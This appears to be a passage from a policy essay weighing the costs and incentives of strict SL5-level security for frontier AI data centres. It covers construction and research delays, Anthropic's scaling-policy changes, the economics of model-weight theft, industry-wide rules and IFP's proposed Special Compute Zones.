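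The most important assumption is that security work sets the opening date. Suppose a building takes 24 months and shielding, conduit and inspections add six. In Dallas, where Song and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at 30 months, the secure building would be ready in the same month as the power, so the developer would lose no capacity. A developer whose own generators were ready after 24 months would lose six months of capacity. Strict security therefore causes the longest delays for developers with the fastest sources of power.

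### Slower research in a closed network

Nobody has published a measurement of how much a closed network slows research, but if it slowed a team by 10% for two years, the team would fall 2.4 months behind. At 25%, it would fall six months behind. Unlike a construction delay, this loss keeps growing for as long as the rules last.

The SL5 draft's data inspections, two-person rule and limits on running code would mainly slow the last and largest experiments, since researchers could do much of their early work outside the enclaves.

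AI agents make the effect harder to predict. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). An agent inside an enclave doesn't need the internet if staff have already brought in the documents and software it uses. But agents work quickly, so waiting for a person delays them more than it delays human staff. If an agent needs approval for one step in 20, and each approval takes as long as ten steps, its work takes 50% longer.

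Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that believes this will worry far more about a 25% slowdown in research than about a $2.7 billion construction bill.

In an essay for IFP, Nevo proposes that the US government build small pilot sites to learn more before anyone commits to a full-scale one. The pilots would run finished models but couldn't do pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Staff could practice the procedures there, and engineers could test the equipment. In an emergency, the pilots could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need much stronger protection. They would show how much the security rules slow people who use and study models, but less about how much the rules slow people who train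 them.

### Acting alone

Although IFP wants strict security, the second part of its *Compute in America* warns that heavy spending on it puts a company at a near-term disadvantage. The third part adds that a company that protects itself against China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind. Nevo calls the result a race to the bottom. None of these works estimates how far behind a company would fall. On the calculations above, the warning is justified for a developer that delays its whole fleet by six months, but too strong for one that delays a fifth of its fleet and can still train its largest model on time.

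Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the same reasoning. It argues that if one developer pauses to put protections in place and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

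This was a retreat from earlier versions of the policy, which presented that level of security as something Anthropic would implement itself. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without them. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones if it could do so at a comparable cost. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

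Anthropic's promise to match competitors could help security spread. If one developer showed that it could run a shielded site without falling behind, Anthropic would be under pressure to follow. But the first developer to build one can't know whether its costs will be comparable to anyone else's. Williams and Freund say Anthropic would also adopt stronger measures if it had a clear lead. A developer with a six-month lead could lose three months to a secure site and still be ahead, but the same delay would put a developer with a lead of a few weeks behind.

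Anthropic took the same position with investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Such warnings are routine, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects.

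Delay is a better reason for Anthropic's caution than money, because the company could afford to accept some loss. It dropped its commitment to pause in the same month that it raised $30 billion, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes, and it has raised far more since. Its legal form also gives it some freedom. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the responsible development of AI against its shareholders' financial interests. A company owned by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders would struggle to stop it from spending $2.7 billion on walls and conduit.

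Other developers had promised even less when Nevo wrote. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security only to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both may have gone further since, but a developer that had moved to SL5 then would have been three levels above DeepMind's plan.

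Some people think a developer that acts alone can do more than give up its lead. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a pause could change what governments do, citing a senior German official who called for a national AI safety institute in response to Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. Williams and Freund similarly think that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk. A secure data center is a much weaker signal, because the developer continues training and few outsiders see the site. Unlike a pause, though, it would give regulators a working example with known costs on which they could base a rule.

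### Preparing without committing

The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare now and switch to SL5 only if necessary avoids much of this dispute. Nevo, who favors the same approach, acknowledges that speed and security conflict, but argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. A developer would lose no research time until it closed the network.

This argument is persuasive for work that doesn't hold up the rest of a project, such as designing secure chips or testing ways to vet staff, but less so for construction. Shielding a hall can still delay its opening, and the people who know how to build sealed rooms could otherwise be working on the next campus. A developer can limit the loss by preparing only the site where it expects to train its most sensitive models.

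Preparing for SL5 also postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to switch. A developer that can switch within six months will still hesitate while its rivals keep their networks open, because slower research would set it back as much then as now.

### What a theft would cost

A developer that avoids strict security can also lose ground, because a rival that steals the weights of its best model catches up in a day without a training run.

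Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security would cut the chance that the rival steals its next model from 50% to 10%. On average, the security would protect 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months of the lead, so it would be worth a one-month delay but not a six-month one. With a lead of a year, it would protect 4.8 months on average. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a developer with a narrow lead benefits from strict security only if it can build quickly.

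Theft mostly helps the thief, probably a state or a company it supports, while a delay helps every competitor, including domestic ones that would never steal a model. A developer that cares mainly about its home market therefore has even less reason to pay for protection. The calculation above also leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to other people.

A stolen model goes out of date as the victim trains better ones, so the thief has to steal again or learn to train its own. The thief also needs chips to run the model for many users. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A country short of chips gains a great deal from skipping a training run, but it still can't serve as many people or run as many AI systems to do research as the victim can.

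Anthropic's argument about weak protections also applies to theft. If the least careful developers set the pace, a thief with a copy of a frontier model and no safeguards is one of them. Anthropic's concern about falling behind is a good reason not to pause alone but a weaker reason to leave the weights exposed, especially if protecting them would delay the developer by only a few weeks.

### The same rules for everyone

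If the US government required every American frontier developer to meet SL5, and each lost six months, they would all have 55% of their planned capacity, and none would lose ground to another. This is why IFP and Anthropic both favor rules that cover the whole industry.

Even a rule that applied to every developer would favor some of them. A developer that had already built shielded halls could comply within months, while one with ordinary halls would have to close them for a retrofit. Tenants would start later than owners because they would first have to renegotiate their leases. Announcing the rule several years ahead would reduce these differences and give developers a strong reason to prepare.

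Foreign developers would not face the same delay. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, a Chinese site. If a site like Colossus 2 had opened six months late while Horinger stayed on schedule, it would have had about eight times Horinger's capacity, and after a year's delay about four times. These figures compare only two sites, and Horinger may not be the largest in China. In June, Epoch AI's data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, around 12% of its estimate for Colossus 2 at the time. The American lead in models may also be much smaller than the lead in chips. Still, American developers appear to have enough of a lead in computing capacity to stay ahead after one short delay that affects them all, but not if there were a new delay every year.

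An agreement that included foreign rivals would keep developers from losing ground to one another and might reduce how much security they need. Anthropic's policy says that companies should defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but that parties inside it need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If the most capable states joined, a developer might need much less security than SL5. But theft is easier to hide than a gigawatt data center, so each government would have to trust that the others had stopped stealing.

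Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* describes a paper in which Anthropic offers to slow or pause frontier development if other leading companies and governments accept the same conditions. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious catch up. Shared security rules would require much less than a pause, so they should be easier to agree on. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own logic should have led it to push harder for regulation.

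### What the government could offset

IFP's proposal for "Special Compute Zones", published in early 2025, would let developers build faster in exchange for stronger security. The federal government would choose areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, such as federal land, existing nuclear sites and the sites of coal plants due to retire. It would also help finance power plants and speed up permits. Companies would have to protect their models against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP argues that this would make strong security commercially sensible.

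To offset the effects of stricter security, the federal government should offer to help developers open their campuses sooner. Suppose a secure campus takes six months longer to build and costs $2.7 billion more. If federal help brought its opening forward by just under seven months, the developer would have as much compute as it would without the security. To break even financially as well, the developer would need the campus to open ten or eleven months sooner. Developers can wait years for turbines and grid connections, so the government could plausibly save them that much time.

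The strongest tool in the proposal is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make suppliers fill orders important to national defense first. IFP would apply it to turbines, transformers and switchgear. This would help a secure campus immediately, but other buyers would wait longer until factories expanded. Delaying rival data centers would strengthen the incentive to accept the security terms, but utilities that need the same transformers to supply homes would face delays too.

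Building on federal land saves less time than a developer might expect. IFP notes that an energy project there automatically triggers an environmental review, which has often slowed such projects considerably. It suggests exempting some work from review, and possibly using the Defense Production Act to waive parts of it. IFP thinks courts would probably defer to the government on national security, but concedes that a waiver would break with current practice. If opponents won even a temporary order to stop work, the developer could lose more time than the zone had saved.

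Cheap loans would help less if they covered only energy. Lowering the interest rate on a $2 billion gas plant from 10% to 6% saves about $60 million a year, less than a fifth of the security premium. Offering the 6% rate on the buildings and the security work too would more than cover the premium. The developer would pay about $1.4 billion a year for a secure building and its power equipment, compared with $1.6 billion for an ordinary one at 10%. Taxpayers would then bear the risk that the developer failed.

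The government can also do things no developer can do for itself. IFP wants security agencies to screen staff, track and protect equipment shipments, and have their own hackers test the sites. Government screening would fill one of the largest gaps in the SL5 draft. But screening could cause delays if the agencies had too few investigators, so a developer would want a deadline for staffing decisions before agreeing to the terms.

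The deal would need enforcement, because a developer would get its land and permits at the start, while its security would depend on what it did for years afterwards. IFP cites the US subsidy program for chip factories, which lets the government require regular reports and take money back. A permit or an early delivery of turbines is harder to take back, so the government would have to rely more on penalties or loans paid in stages. IFP also admits that the existing federal standards it would require are only a baseline and would not stop the most sophisticated attackers.

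Few companies could use such a zone. A 5 GW campus would cost about $205 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, and the zone's minimum size would exclude a smaller developer that wanted one secure hall. The government-owned sites Nevo proposes could serve several developers, but Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $20 billion to $80 billion would buy between half a gigawatt and two gigawatts, enough for some of the most sensitive work but far less than the industry uses.

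Faster permits can't make up for slower research for long either. If closed networks made researchers 25% slower, a campus that opened six months early would lose its advantage after two years. To prevent that, the government could help developers use pilot sites to find out which rules slow their work the most and whether other measures could give the same protection.
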